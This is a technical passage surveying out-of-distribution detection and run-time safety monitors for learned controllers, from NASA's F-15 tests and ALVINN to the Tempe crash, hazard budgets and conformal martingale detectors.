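Johann Schumann, Pramod Gupta and others at NASA's Ames Research Center built a Confidence Tool for the same purpose. It treats the network's weights as uncertain and calculates how much the output could vary. Gupta, Guenther and colleagues tested it in simulated flight at 20,000 feet and three-quarters of the speed of sound. The confidence interval around the network's correction was narrow in normal flight. It widened when a canard (a small control surface ahead of the wing) failed, and narrowed again as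 the network learned. Jacklin and colleagues suggest using the interval's width to decide when to start and stop learning, and eventually to support certification. They also report that the tool can't distinguish the best solution from a poorer one nearby, so a narrow interval doesn't guarantee a good correction.

The safety monitors that protected the F-15 in its flight tests were simpler. Larson, Burken and colleagues, in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, were mainly worried that a faulty network would suddenly command a control surface to its limit and hold it there, which could overload the airframe. Their first monitor returned the aircraft to its conventional controls whenever a quantity such as speed or acceleration left a permitted range. In simulation this was too slow. The monitor disconnected the network at 6 g, but momentum carried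 the aircraft to about 10.5 g.

The team therefore added a "floating limiter", which puts a moving window around the rate at which the network's command changes. The command can change quickly inside the window, but the window moves slowly. If the command keeps changing in one direction, it reaches the edge, where the limiter holds it back and signals the network to stop learning. If this continues for a fraction of a second, the conventional controls take over. The limiter kept the same simulated fault to about 2.3 g. It also triggered false alarms, and in a few simulated cases it disconnected the network almost as soon as the network was switched on.

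The limiter met a safety requirement in the strict sense. The engineers had identified a hazard, and the pilot had limited the acceleration that any disconnection could cause to 2 g vertically and 0.5 g sideways, relative to steady flight. Simulations then showed whether the monitor kept within those limits. But the limiter and the first monitor checked the aircraft's state and the network's commands, not how unfamiliar the network's inputs were. Engineers could work out safe limits for the state and commands without knowing anything about the training data.

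### Distributional change as an AI safety problem

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) brought the concern to machine learning researchers in general. The paper is about accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. "Robustness to distributional shift" is one of its five research problems. Its running example is a cleaning robot, which could do a lot of damage in an office by using harsh chemicals that worked well on factory floors. If the office has a pet, the robot may try to wash it with soap.

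Amodei and colleagues suppose that developers train a model on one distribution, p₀, and use it on another, p*. The model has plenty of correct answers to learn from during training but few or none afterwards. Their first goal is for the model to perform well on p* often. Their second is for it to recognise when it is performing badly, so that it can act cautiously or ask a person for help. The second goal is close to, but not the same as, detecting unfamiliar inputs, because it concerns the model's errors rather than unfamiliarity.

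One established approach assumes covariate shift, meaning that the mix of inputs changes but the correct answer for each input doesn't. Developers can then estimate performance on the deployment distribution p* by weighting each training example by p*(x)/p₀(x), where p₀ is the training distribution. If dusk scenes make up 1% of the training images but half of what a car meets in service, each dusk image gets a weight of 50. The estimate then depends heavily on a few images, and it can't be made if the training data contain no dusk scenes. Amodei and colleagues raise the more serious safety objection that nobody can test the assumption without correct answers from p*, so the system may fail silently.

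According to the paper, estimating a model's error rate directly from unlabelled data is more promising. This could work even when the new data look nothing like the old, because the method would only need to report that the error rate is high. But it also requires assumptions, such as that certain errors are independent of one another.

Amodei and colleagues also warn that a safety check may itself depend on a trained model, such as one that judges whether a route is clear, and can then fail on the same unfamiliar inputs as the controller. They write that a better way to detect these failures, preferably with statistical assurances about how often they will happen, "seems critical to building safe and predictable systems". Most modern detectors are also trained models, so the warning applies to them too.

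Amodei and colleagues note that a system may not have time to ask a person what to do when it detects an unfamiliar input. Control engineers had methods for choosing cautious actions under uncertainty, but as far as they knew, nobody had combined these methods with the detection of out-of-distribution (OOD) failures. ALVINN had done something simpler in 1992 when it slowed down on unfamiliar roads.

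Later work has continued to treat distribution shift as an AI safety problem. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) matches specific causes of shift with specific safety problems and suggests methods that the two fields could share. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) finds no general rule that a larger distance between distributions means a greater risk of catastrophe, because the risk depends on which features changed and how robust the system is to those changes.

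### A robot with something to fall back on

A year after *Concrete Problems*, Richter and Roy connected a novelty detector to a fallback behaviour in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection* (2017). Their robot navigated using a camera and a neural network. An autoencoder checked whether each image was novel, much as in ALVINN, and if it was, the robot switched from the network to a slower, safe behaviour. In familiar kinds of environment, the robot travelled 50% faster than with the safe behaviour alone. In new ones, it could safely collect images for further training.

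The detector let the robot move faster. Without it, the robot could still have been safe by moving cautiously everywhere. Richter and Roy concluded that they could deploy the robot in any environment "without concern for whether it has received the appropriate training". This strong claim holds only if the detector catches the images on which the network would go wrong.

They chose an autoencoder because they doubted the main alternative, which is to run several versions of a network and treat disagreement among them as a measure of uncertainty. They warned that such estimates may be inaccurate for inputs very different from the training data. Lütjens, Everett and How nevertheless used that kind of estimate in 2018 for a robot moving among pedestrians. Their robot became more cautious around people who behaved in unfamiliar ways, rather than switching to a separate controller.

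### DARPA pays for monitors

In August 2017, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which had been the main funder of Pomerleau's work, announced Assured Autonomy, a research programme on run-time checking for systems such as driverless vehicles and drones (DARPA, 2017). Route Fifty's *Self-improvement for autonomous systems* (2017) quotes a report on why the military needed this. According to the report, designers should establish that a system is trustworthy, but its trustworthiness will inevitably vary in use, and the ability to have this "assessed and dealt with at run time is essential".

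DARPA's briefing for applicants illustrated the problem by comparing two brakes. The first was an electronic brake operated by the driver. The second braked automatically to avoid a collision, using a trained network to interpret the camera images and a controller that learns how the car responds. According to the briefing, engineers could provide safety assurance for the first but not for the second.

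The programme's answer was "continual assurance". SRI's *ALES in Assured Autonomy (DARPA)* explains that developers give a provisional assurance of safety at design time, and the system then monitors, updates and re-evaluates it in operation. This gave run-time monitors a more important role than they had in ALVINN, because they had to check that the provisional evidence from design and testing still applied.

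DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* page gives as a reason for the programme that existing methods assume a system stops learning once it is in service. NASA had faced this problem with the F-15. But the programme also covered networks that stay fixed while their surroundings change, as ALVINN's network did. Its research included the emergency-braking detector that Cai and Koutsoukos developed at Vanderbilt University and a demonstration with a taxiing aircraft. Galois, a software company in the programme, said its work would include detecting and correcting anomalies in a system's environment.

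Some of the Vanderbilt results show how difficult the task was. Koutsoukos's *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* describes a detector that was trained on more than 23,000 airport images of aeroplanes and ground vehicles, then tested on whether it recognised people as new. The AUROC was about 0.85, so if an image of an aeroplane or vehicle were randomly paired with an image of a person, the detector would rate the person as less unusual roughly 15% of the time. An airport operator would especially want a detector to notice a person in front of an aircraft.

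### When did detection become a requirement?

Bishop wrote in 1994 that the difficulty of demonstrating reliable outputs limited the use of neural networks in "many industrial applications". About a decade later, when a learned component was helping to fly an aircraft, Gupta and colleagues opened their account of the Confidence Tool with almost the same sentence, but with "safety critical" in place of "industrial".

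Later papers described handling unfamiliar inputs as a requirement. Richter and Roy wrote in 2017 that robots "must be able to safely handle" situations unlike their training examples. Around 2020, Chen, Yoon and Shao went further in *Task-Aware Novelty Detection for Visual-based Deep Learning in Autonomous Systems*, writing that safety-critical systems such as self-driving cars "must be able to detect situations" in which the model can't make a trustworthy prediction. Richter and Roy required only a safe outcome, which a robot could also achieve by always moving slowly, while Chen and colleagues required detection specifically. In 2021, *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection* argued that novelty detection "becomes a safety measure" because engineers can't completely test or formally verify such systems.

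The "must" in these three statements expresses only an opinion about what systems need. None of the statements comes from a hazard analysis of a specific vehicle or specifies how many missed detections would be acceptable. Of the projects described so far, the SMIRK braking demonstrator of 2022 is the first in which OOD detection is a safety requirement in the strict sense, because its developers derived the requirement from the hazard of ghost braking. Their requirement is also narrower than that of Chen and colleagues, who want an alarm whenever the prediction is untrustworthy, even if the input looks entirely familiar.

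## Why require detection, and does the argument hold?

People who write that a learned controller "must" detect unfamiliar inputs seldom set out their full reasoning. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Test results limit a controller's error rate only for inputs drawn in the same way as the test data.
2. On other inputs, a trained model can be wrong without giving any sign of doubt.
3. In a control loop, small errors lead to stranger inputs, which cause more errors.
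4. Nobody can list in advance everything that an open environment will contain.
5. Any claim that the controller is safe therefore depends on a condition: its inputs must resemble those in the tests.
6. The system must check this condition while it operates.

Most of these statements have good evidence. The final step, from stating a condition to requiring a detector, needs more support than it usually gets.

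### What a test result covers

Suppose a pedestrian detector makes no mistakes on 3,000 independent test scenes. A standard calculation gives 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 1 in 1,000. This assumes that the car will meet scenes drawn from the same distribution as the test scenes. If 2% of the scenes in service come from a different distribution, the test puts no limit on the error rate for those, and the overall rate could be as high as 2.1%.

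The Safety-Critical Systems Club (2022), a professional network, likewise states in its guidance for developers, *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems*, that a trained component is valid only for inputs consistent with the data used to develop it. The Club distinguishes inconsistent inputs from a shift in the mix of classes, which developers may cause by adding synthetic examples of a rare class to the training data.

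### Confident and wrong

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that ReLU classifiers, which are very common, become more confident as their inputs get further from the training data. A ReLU unit outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive one on unchanged. A network of these units divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

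As an input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, it eventually enters an outer region and stays there. The gap between the top two scores then grows in proportion to the multiplier, and softmax turns this growing gap into a confidence that approaches 100%. With two classes, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%. This happens in almost every direction, provided no two classes have identical linear parts in that region.

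Hein and colleagues say that their theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel brightness has a maximum and an image can't be scaled up indefinitely. They also show that networks whose outputs depend on the distance to stored training examples give all classes nearly equal probability far from the data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) gives a remedy for ReLU networks, which is to add an extra class whose score dominates the others far from the training data. Developers can therefore avoid unlimited overconfidence, which is a fault of common designs.

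Many controllers don't report any confidence. A network that outputs a braking force outputs one for a mattress in the road just as it does for a car. *Can you trust your Agent?* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2024) describes controllers trained by trial and error as failing "silently" for this reason.

### How errors grow in a loop

ALVINN learned by imitating a human driver. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how badly this can go wrong. Let ε be the probability that the controller departs from the expert's action, averaged over the situations the expert meets, and let each bad step cost at most 1. The argument for a drive of T steps is short:

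1. The chance that the controller makes any mistake while still on the expert's route is at most Tε.
2. After a mistake, the vehicle may be somewhere the expert never went. The controller has no training examples for that place, so it may get every later step wrong, at a cost of at most T.
3. The expected extra cost is therefore at most Tε × T.

In symbols, where J is the expected total cost, π the controller and π* the expert:

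J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

A program that sorts 1,000 unrelated photographs with an error rate ε of 1 in 10,000 would make 0.1 mistakes on average. For a controller with the same ε that makes ten decisions a second, the quadratic bound allows 100 bad steps in 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds, of driving. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that some problems do show this quadratic growth. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes it to the learner's inability to recover from mistakes.

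Errors can grow faster than the quadratic bound when actions are continuous, such as steering angles. The bound assumes that the controller usually matches the expert's action exactly, which is possible for chess moves but not for an angle. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs control problems in which the error of any smooth, deterministic imitator grows exponentially with the length of the task. This happens even though the system is stable, meaning that disturbances die away if left alone. In one simulation, sending no commands gave larger errors at first but smaller errors in the end than every learned controller tested.

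These are worst cases. If a vehicle that has drifted slightly can recover within a few steps, a mistake has little effect. If it can't, a detector would have to catch the drift early, while the images still look much like the training data, because later the errors may be too large to correct.

### Events that nobody listed

The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448, known as SOTIF, includes the idea of "unknown unknowns", potentially harmful conditions that the designers did not consider. Haider and colleagues imitated such conditions with a simulated robot arm that had learned to pick up a box and move it to a target. They changed one thing at a time, ran 100 episodes, and counted those in which the box fell to the floor or dropped more than 10 cm onto the table. They then replayed these episodes to see whether freezing the arm early enough would have prevented the fall.

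| Change after training | Episodes with a dangerous drop | Preventable by freezing the arm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – |
| Box starts near the table's edge | 12 | 11 |
| Box 20 times heavier | 30 | 30 |
| Sphere instead of a box | 36 | 32 |
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 52 | 51 |
| Box already moving | 68 | 27 |

The controller was safe in every episode under its training conditions, so those tests gave no warning of the results under other conditions. But unfamiliar conditions were often harmless too. With the box near the edge of the table, 88 of the 100 episodes had no dangerous drop. As Haider and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment also has an unavoidable weakness, because a disturbance is no longer unknown once a researcher has chosen it.

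### From a condition to a detector

Hodge and colleagues argue that safety claims hold only within the operational design domain (ODD), so the system must detect when it has left that domain. They use OOD detection for this. However, some ODD conditions are easier to check in other ways. A car can compare its position with a map and measure rain with a rain sensor. The OOD detector is needed mainly for conditions that nobody wrote down or that no simple sensor can measure.

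*VLA-Scope* (2026) treats unfamiliarity and danger separately for a robot run by a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and written instructions into movements. Some of its classifiers detect whether the input has shifted, and a separate predictor estimates the risk that the task will fail.

The Safety-Critical Systems Club's objective is that a system should "tolerate" inputs inconsistent with its training, which its guidance divides into detecting such an input and responding appropriately. This broader objective seems a better conclusion from the argument than detection alone, because an alarm achieves nothing by itself. However, the objective does not specify how reliable the detection must be.

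### Deriving a requirement from a hazard budget

A hazard budget divides a tolerable rate of dangerous failures among their causes. Let h be the total rate of hazards per hour of operation.

1. The controller mishandles some familiar inputs. Call the resulting rate of hazards h_in.
2. OOD episodes begin at a rate of r per hour, and a fraction q of them would lead to a hazardous output. With no protection, they would add r·q hazards per hour.
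3. The detector misses a fraction m of these dangerous episodes, and each miss becomes a hazard.
4. It catches the other 1 − m, but the fallback then fails with probability f.

Adding these up gives:

h = h_in + r·q·[m + (1 − m)·f]

If h must not exceed a target H, the miss probability must satisfy:

m ≤ [(H − h_in)/(r·q) − f] / (1 − f)

Suppose the target is 1 hazard in 100,000 hours (H = 10⁻⁵) and familiar inputs account for half of it (h_in = 5 × 10⁻⁶). Suppose also that an OOD episode occurs once in 100 hours (r = 0.01), one in ten is dangerous (q = 0.1), and the fallback fails once in 1,000 times (f = 0.001). Without a detector, the hazard rate would be about 100 times the target. To meet the target, the detector can miss at most about one dangerous episode in 250 (m ≤ 0.004). Researchers who report FPR@95 with OOD inputs as the positives compare detectors at a threshold that misses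 one OOD input in 20.

The answer is very sensitive to the other figures:

| Figures | Largest permissible m |
|---|---|
| As above | 0.004 |
| OOD episodes ten times rarer (r = 0.001) | 0.049 |
| Half of OOD episodes dangerous (q = 0.5) | 0 |
| Fallback fails once in 100 times (f = 0.01) | No value is low enough |

With q = 0.5, the fallback's failures use up the rest of the budget, so the detector would have to be perfect. With f = 0.01, even a perfect detector would not be enough. If dangerous OOD episodes occurred fewer than 5 times per million hours, the system would meet its target without a detector.

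Nobody can measure most of these terms well. Counting OOD episodes requires recognising them, and a log of the detector's alarms omits the ones it missed. The fraction q depends on the kind of surprise. It ranged from 12% to 68% in Haider and colleagues' experiment, and a developer can't calculate an average that includes kinds nobody has thought of.

The miss probability m is the hardest quantity to establish, because it refers only to dangerous episodes. A detector could flag nearly every harmless snowfall and still miss most of the obstacles that cause crashes. Showing with 95% confidence that m is below 0.004 takes about 750 independent dangerous episodes with no misses. At the rate assumed here, a fleet would need to operate for about 750,000 hours to encounter that many. Developers can stage such episodes instead, but then the result applies only to the kinds they staged.

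Engineers can measure f by triggering the fallback on purpose, though an easy test will make the fallback look more effective than it is. Freezing the robot arm in time would have prevented every dangerous drop of the heavy box but fewer than half of those with the moving box. The best-defined term is h_in, because it concerns inputs like the test data. Demonstrating a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ by driving alone would still take about 600,000 hours without a hazard.

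The formula also leaves out false alarms on inputs the controller would have handled correctly. A car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. With one such alarm an hour, a fallback that caused harm once in 200,000 uses would exhaust the remaining budget. The calculation is still useful because it shows which assumptions a claimed miss rate depends on.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs what the software had recorded. The first entry in that record comes from radar and the rest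 come from lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
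| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected her in good time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her label, it discarded her previous positions, so she repeatedly appeared to be standing still as she walked steadily across the road. Even a correct label might not have been enough, because the software was not designed to assign pedestrians away from a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road.

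The software identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber, concerned about false alarms, had programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second, then brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Braking could no longer do so, so the software sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at about 39 mph. The operator, who was supposed to intervene, had been looking down towards a phone until about a second before impact. The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors.

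An OOD alarm might not have helped. The car was inside its ODD, which allowed night driving on that road at up to 45 mph. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks. A detector that scored whole camera images might well have classed the scene as in-distribution. One that scored individual objects might have flagged the pedestrian, depending on how many people pushing bicycles at night were in its training data.

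Uber's software already had something like an unfamiliarity alarm. It labelled unknown objects "other", and it applied that label 5.2 seconds before impact. But it treated such objects as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. The label also changed repeatedly, and a consistency monitor could have used those changes as a warning without any model of the training distribution. Either signal came early enough, since the NTSB estimated that full braking at any time in the first 3.5 seconds after detection would have stopped the car short of the woman. An early sound might also have made the operator look up. However, a car that brakes at every uncertain label would probably brake far too often, and Uber had added the one-second delay to avoid unnecessary emergency manoeuvres.

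The crash is therefore weaker evidence for OOD detection than it may first seem. In the hazard budget, it belongs mostly under h_in, because people crossing the road were a known hazard within the ODD. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a version from September 2018 recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

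### Narrowing the operational design domain

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it limited its cars to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. A narrower operational design domain reduces the rate of out-of-distribution episodes, and a lower speed gives the fallback more time, but both restrictions make the system much less useful.

The boundary of the operational design domain (ODD) still needs checking. In Tempe, Uber's software refused to engage away from the mapped route, but the company relied on the operators to judge whether the weather was acceptable. Unexpected events can also happen within a narrow ODD; for example, a mattress can fall off a lorry on a one-mile loop.

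### Adding different sensors

The Tempe car carried a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. Having several kinds of sensor protects against the failure of one kind, such as a camera blinded by the sun. It did not help here, because one piece of software interpreted all the signals and made the same mistake whichever sensor had detected the woman.

A separate system with its own logic would have been more useful. The car, a Volvo, came with automatic emergency braking, but it was off whenever Uber's software was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed ideal sensors. A second system like this does not need to measure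 how unfamiliar a situation is, but it covers only the hazards its designers chose, and conditions such as thick fog may cause both systems to fail at once.

### Proving properties of the network

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a network has some property for every input in a defined set. For image classifiers, the usual property is that the answer stays the same for all inputs within a small distance of a given example:

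f(x′) = f(x) whenever ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ

The Safety-Critical Systems Club describes such results as a "ball" around each training sample. The proof shows only that the answer is constant within the ball, and that answer can still be wrong. An OOD input typically lies outside every ball, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

Control theory can sometimes guarantee that a whole system stays within safe limits, but Haider and colleagues report that strong guarantees of this kind are possible only for problems with few dimensions. The guarantees also require a model of how the system behaves, and a change such as a box 20 times heavier makes that model wrong.

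### Widening the training data

Better data can prevent much of the compounding described above. In DAgger, a method proposed by Ross and colleagues, the learned controller drives, an expert supplies the right action for each situation it gets into, and the developers add these examples to the training set and retrain. Under certain assumptions, the expected total error then grows roughly in proportion to the length of the drive instead of its square. The method needs an expert available throughout and somewhere safe for the controller to make mistakes.

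In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) showed that a simpler method can be enough. They add random noise to the expert's actions while collecting data, so the examples include recoveries from small deviations. This provably avoids exponential growth in error if the expert's control keeps the system stable. If the system is stable without control, the controller can instead commit to several actions before it uses another measurement. Committing to several actions would be a poor choice for emergency braking, because the next image may show a pedestrian.

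These methods all deal with deviations that begin with small errors. They don't supply examples of objects or conditions that the expert never encountered. Developers can collect such examples too, but *SAFECAST* (2026) reports that vision-language-action controllers, though skilled at handling objects, remain sensitive to differences between training and use.

Developers could also train the controller to estimate its own chance of success, with no separate detector. *CalVLA* (2026) did this for a robot, using records of whether its tasks had succeeded. The resulting confidence estimates distinguished failures from successes better than several methods that left the controller unchanged, but not clearly better than a simple linear readout. The robot also completed fewer tasks on average. In a hazard budget, such training could lower m while raising h_in, so developers would have to measure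 both.

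## How does a detector for a controller work, step by step?

The hazard budget uses a single number for a detector, its probability of missing a dangerous episode. To produce an alarm, a typical detector scores how strange each input is, compares the score with those of familiar inputs, and combines the results over time. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Feiyang Cai and Xenofon Koutsoukos, describes these three calculations for the simulated braking system, in which a network estimates the distance to a stopped car from camera images.

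### Two sets of images

The perception network learned from 8,160 images. Cai and Koutsoukos trained the detector on the same images, which they call the proper training set. They then recorded 2,040 more under the same random conditions as a calibration set.

The calibration images have to be ones the detector was not trained on. A model usually fits its training images better than others, so if those were used for calibration, ordinary new images would look unusual by comparison.

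Each calibration image receives a nonconformity score, which is higher when the image is less like the training set. The car then needs to store only the detector's network and a sorted list of 2,040 scores. Some older methods measure the distance to the nearest training examples, so the car would have to store the whole training set and search it 20 times a second.

### Scoring one image

Cai and Koutsoukos tried two scores. One uses a variational autoencoder (VAE). Like ALVINN's second set of outputs, it compresses an image and then reconstructs it, but it compresses the image into a probability distribution over codes instead of a single code. The detector draws N codes from this distribution, turns each back into an image, and measures the squared difference from the original:

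α_k = ‖z − z′_k‖²

Here z is the camera image and z′_k is the k-th reconstruction. A VAE trained only on images of light rain will probably reconstruct images of heavy rain badly, so the score will be high.

The other score comes from deep support vector data description (SVDD). The older form of this method, which Liu and colleagues used on flight data, looks for the smallest sphere around the normal examples. The deep form trains a neural network φ to map the training images as close as possible to a fixed centre c, by minimising

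(1/n) Σ ‖φ(z_i) − c‖² + a penalty on large weights

The score of a new image is its squared distance from the centre:

α = ‖φ(z) − c‖²

A network that mapped every image to c would make all the distances zero and detect nothing. Designers therefore leave out constant terms and bounded activation functions, which make this solution easy to reach. Cai and Koutsoukos also started from the weights of a trained autoencoder and set c to the average of the network's initial outputs.

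### From a score to a p-value

A squared error of 300 means little by itself, so the detector compares it with the stored list:

p = (number of calibration scores ≥ α) / (number of calibration images)

If 102 of the 2,040 calibration images scored at least as high as the new one, the p-value is 0.05. If only 20 did, it is about 0.01. Many versions of the formula add 1 to both counts so that the p-value is never zero. Researchers call this method conformal anomaly detection. If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. The p-value is then spread evenly between 0 and 1, and it falls below 0.01 about 1% of the time, whatever the distribution of the scores.

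A detector that raised an alarm on every p-value below 0.01 would still give too many false alarms to be useful in a car. At 20 images a second, it would check 72,000 images an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per image would give about 720 false alarms an hour. Reducing that to one an hour while judging each image separately would require a threshold of 1/72,000. With 2,040 calibration images, the smallest p-value above zero is 1/2,040, so the developers would need at least 35 times as many calibration images. Combining the evidence from several images requires less calibration data.

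### Accumulating evidence

Cai and Koutsoukos took their method of combining p-values from *Plug-in martingales for testing exchangeability on-line* (2012), which explains it as a game. A player starts with a capital of 1 and bets on a sequence of events without ever risking bankruptcy. If the bets are fair, the player is unlikely to become rich, so a large capital is evidence that something has changed. Statisticians call the capital in such a fair game a martingale. Here the player bets that the p-values will be small, and after N of them the capital is

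M_N = ε p₁^(ε−1) × ε p₂^(ε−1) × … × ε p_N^(ε−1)

This is the power martingale. The exponent parameter ε lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller ε stakes more on very small p-values. With ε = 0.5, each p-value multiplies the capital by 0.5/√p:

| p-value | Capital multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 |
| 0.04 | 2.5 |
| 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 1.00 | 0.5 |

Three p-values of 0.01 in a row multiply the capital by 5 × 5 × 5 = 125, which passes a threshold of 100. To avoid having to choose ε, Cai and Koutsoukos average the power martingale over all values of ε from 0 to 1:

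M = ∫₀¹ ∏ ε p_i^(ε−1) dε

For the same three p-values this average is about 165.

If the p-values are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the bet is fair. Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939, then limits how often luck alone can produce a large capital. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives it in this form, for a capital that is never negative:

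P(M ever reaches a) ≤ (starting capital) / a

*Retrain or not retrain* (2021) points out that with a starting capital of 1 and a threshold of 100, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%. This guarantee is much stronger than a 1% false-alarm rate per image, because it covers the whole run, however long it lasts.

However, the player usually loses money when nothing is wrong. With ε = 0.5, a typical familiar image multiplies the capital by about 0.82. After 100 such images, or five seconds of driving, the capital is roughly four billionths. Reaching 100 would then take 15 consecutive p-values of 0.01, instead of three. After an hour, the detector would be practically unable to respond.

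A practical detector therefore has to forget. The SVDD version calculates M from only the last N images. The VAE version calculates M from N reconstructions of the current image, then adds up the results with a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, a procedure that dates from 1954:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + log M_{t−1} − δ)

Subtracting the constant δ at each step lowers the sum S while the images are familiar, and the detector raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold τ. With δ = 6 and τ = 156, for example, each image with log M = 25 would add 19 to S, and a run of them would trigger an alarm at the ninth addition.

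With forgetting, the guarantee no longer covers the whole run. Each new window starts with a capital of 1, so the theory guarantees only that at most 1% of windows reach 100. At 20 windows a second, that again permits up to 720 an hour, though the actual number would probably be much lower. Cai and Koutsoukos chose their thresholds by trial, looking for settings that kept the average delay below 25 images.

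### The braking experiment

Precipitation in the simulator can go up to 100, far above the training maximum of 20. Each test episode began with precipitation between 0 and 10. After 10 to 30 images, it started to climb by 0.1 to 0.5 per image, then stopped climbing between the 90th and 110th image. The rain changed only the camera images, not the tyres' grip.

The distance estimate was wrong by 0.56 m on average on ordinary test images. In one episode, the precipitation passed 20 after two seconds, the error grew to almost 11 m, and the car hit the car in front.

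Any alarm in the 108 in-distribution episodes counted as a false alarm, and any of the 92 OOD episodes with no alarm counted as a miss. For each N, the table gives the setting with the fewest false alarms, with ties broken by shorter delay.

| Detector | N | False alarms | Misses | Average delay | Run time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 5 | 0 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 0.99 s | 19 ms |
| VAE | 10 | 0 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 0.93 s | 37 ms |
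| VAE | 20 | 0 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 0.92 s | 75 ms |
| SVDD | 5 | 1 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 1.04 s | 2 ms |
| SVDD | 10 | 0 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 0.89 s | 2 ms |
| SVDD | 20 | 0 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 0.66 s | 2 ms |

A new image arrives every 50 ms. The paper describes both detectors as fast enough for real-time use, but the VAE with 20 reconstructions takes 75 ms, so it could not keep up on the test computer. SVDD takes about half as long as the perception network because it processes each image once and only updates the window.

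The delay starts when the precipitation passes 20. A car travelling at 90 km/h covers about 17 m in 0.66 seconds and 25 m in one second. Some delay is unavoidable when rain increases gradually, because the first images beyond the boundary hardly differ from the last ones inside it.

These are good results for a small test. With no misses in 92 episodes, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is about 3%, whereas the example hazard budget allowed 0.4%. The 108 familiar episodes amount to perhaps 13 minutes of driving, so a detector that raised no false alarms in them might still raise as many as 14 an hour. The paper also mentions no separate episodes for choosing the thresholds. Choosing them on the test episodes may have made the results look better than they would on new drives. The test included only one disturbance, rain.

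A second test used a network that steers directly from camera images and an attack that paints black lines on the road to mislead the network. The detector raised an alarm in all 105 attacked episodes, though only 69 of them ended in a crash.

### What the guarantee covers

The conformal guarantee limits false alarms, meaning alarms on inputs from the same source as the calibration data, but it doesn't limit misses. If a developer replaces the nonconformity score with a random number, the p-values are evenly spread for every image. A threshold of 0.01 then produces alarms on 1% of familiar images and also on only 1% of images of a blizzard. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) explains that the guarantee is a property of the calibration procedure, not of the anomaly detector. How many unfamiliar inputs the detector catches depends on the score, and developers have to test that separately.

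Even the limit on false alarms requires the data to be exchangeable, which means that every ordering of the sequence is equally probable. This holds for independent draws from one distribution. Consecutive video frames from a drive are not exchangeable, because shuffling them would make the car appear to jump back and forth along the road.

In one episode of the braking experiment, for example, the weather was familiar, but the car passed a speed-limit sign that the VAE reconstructed poorly, and the p-values stayed low until the sign was out of view. If frames were independent, three p-values in a row would be 0.01 or less about once in a million times. When one sign causes all three, such runs occur about as often as such signs do. A sign in view for half a second affects ten frames, and ten p-values of 0.01 would multiply the capital by almost 10 million.

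Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that the frames are correlated and that without a window the evidence would keep growing even on familiar images. They argue that the frames in a short window can count as exchangeable if they differ mainly through random noise. But the p-values compare those frames with the calibration images. Ten near-identical pictures of a sign may be exchangeable with one another but not with 2,040 calibration pictures from many different moments. The VAE version has the same weakness because its N reconstructions all come from one image. If that image is unusual, they will probably all have low p-values.

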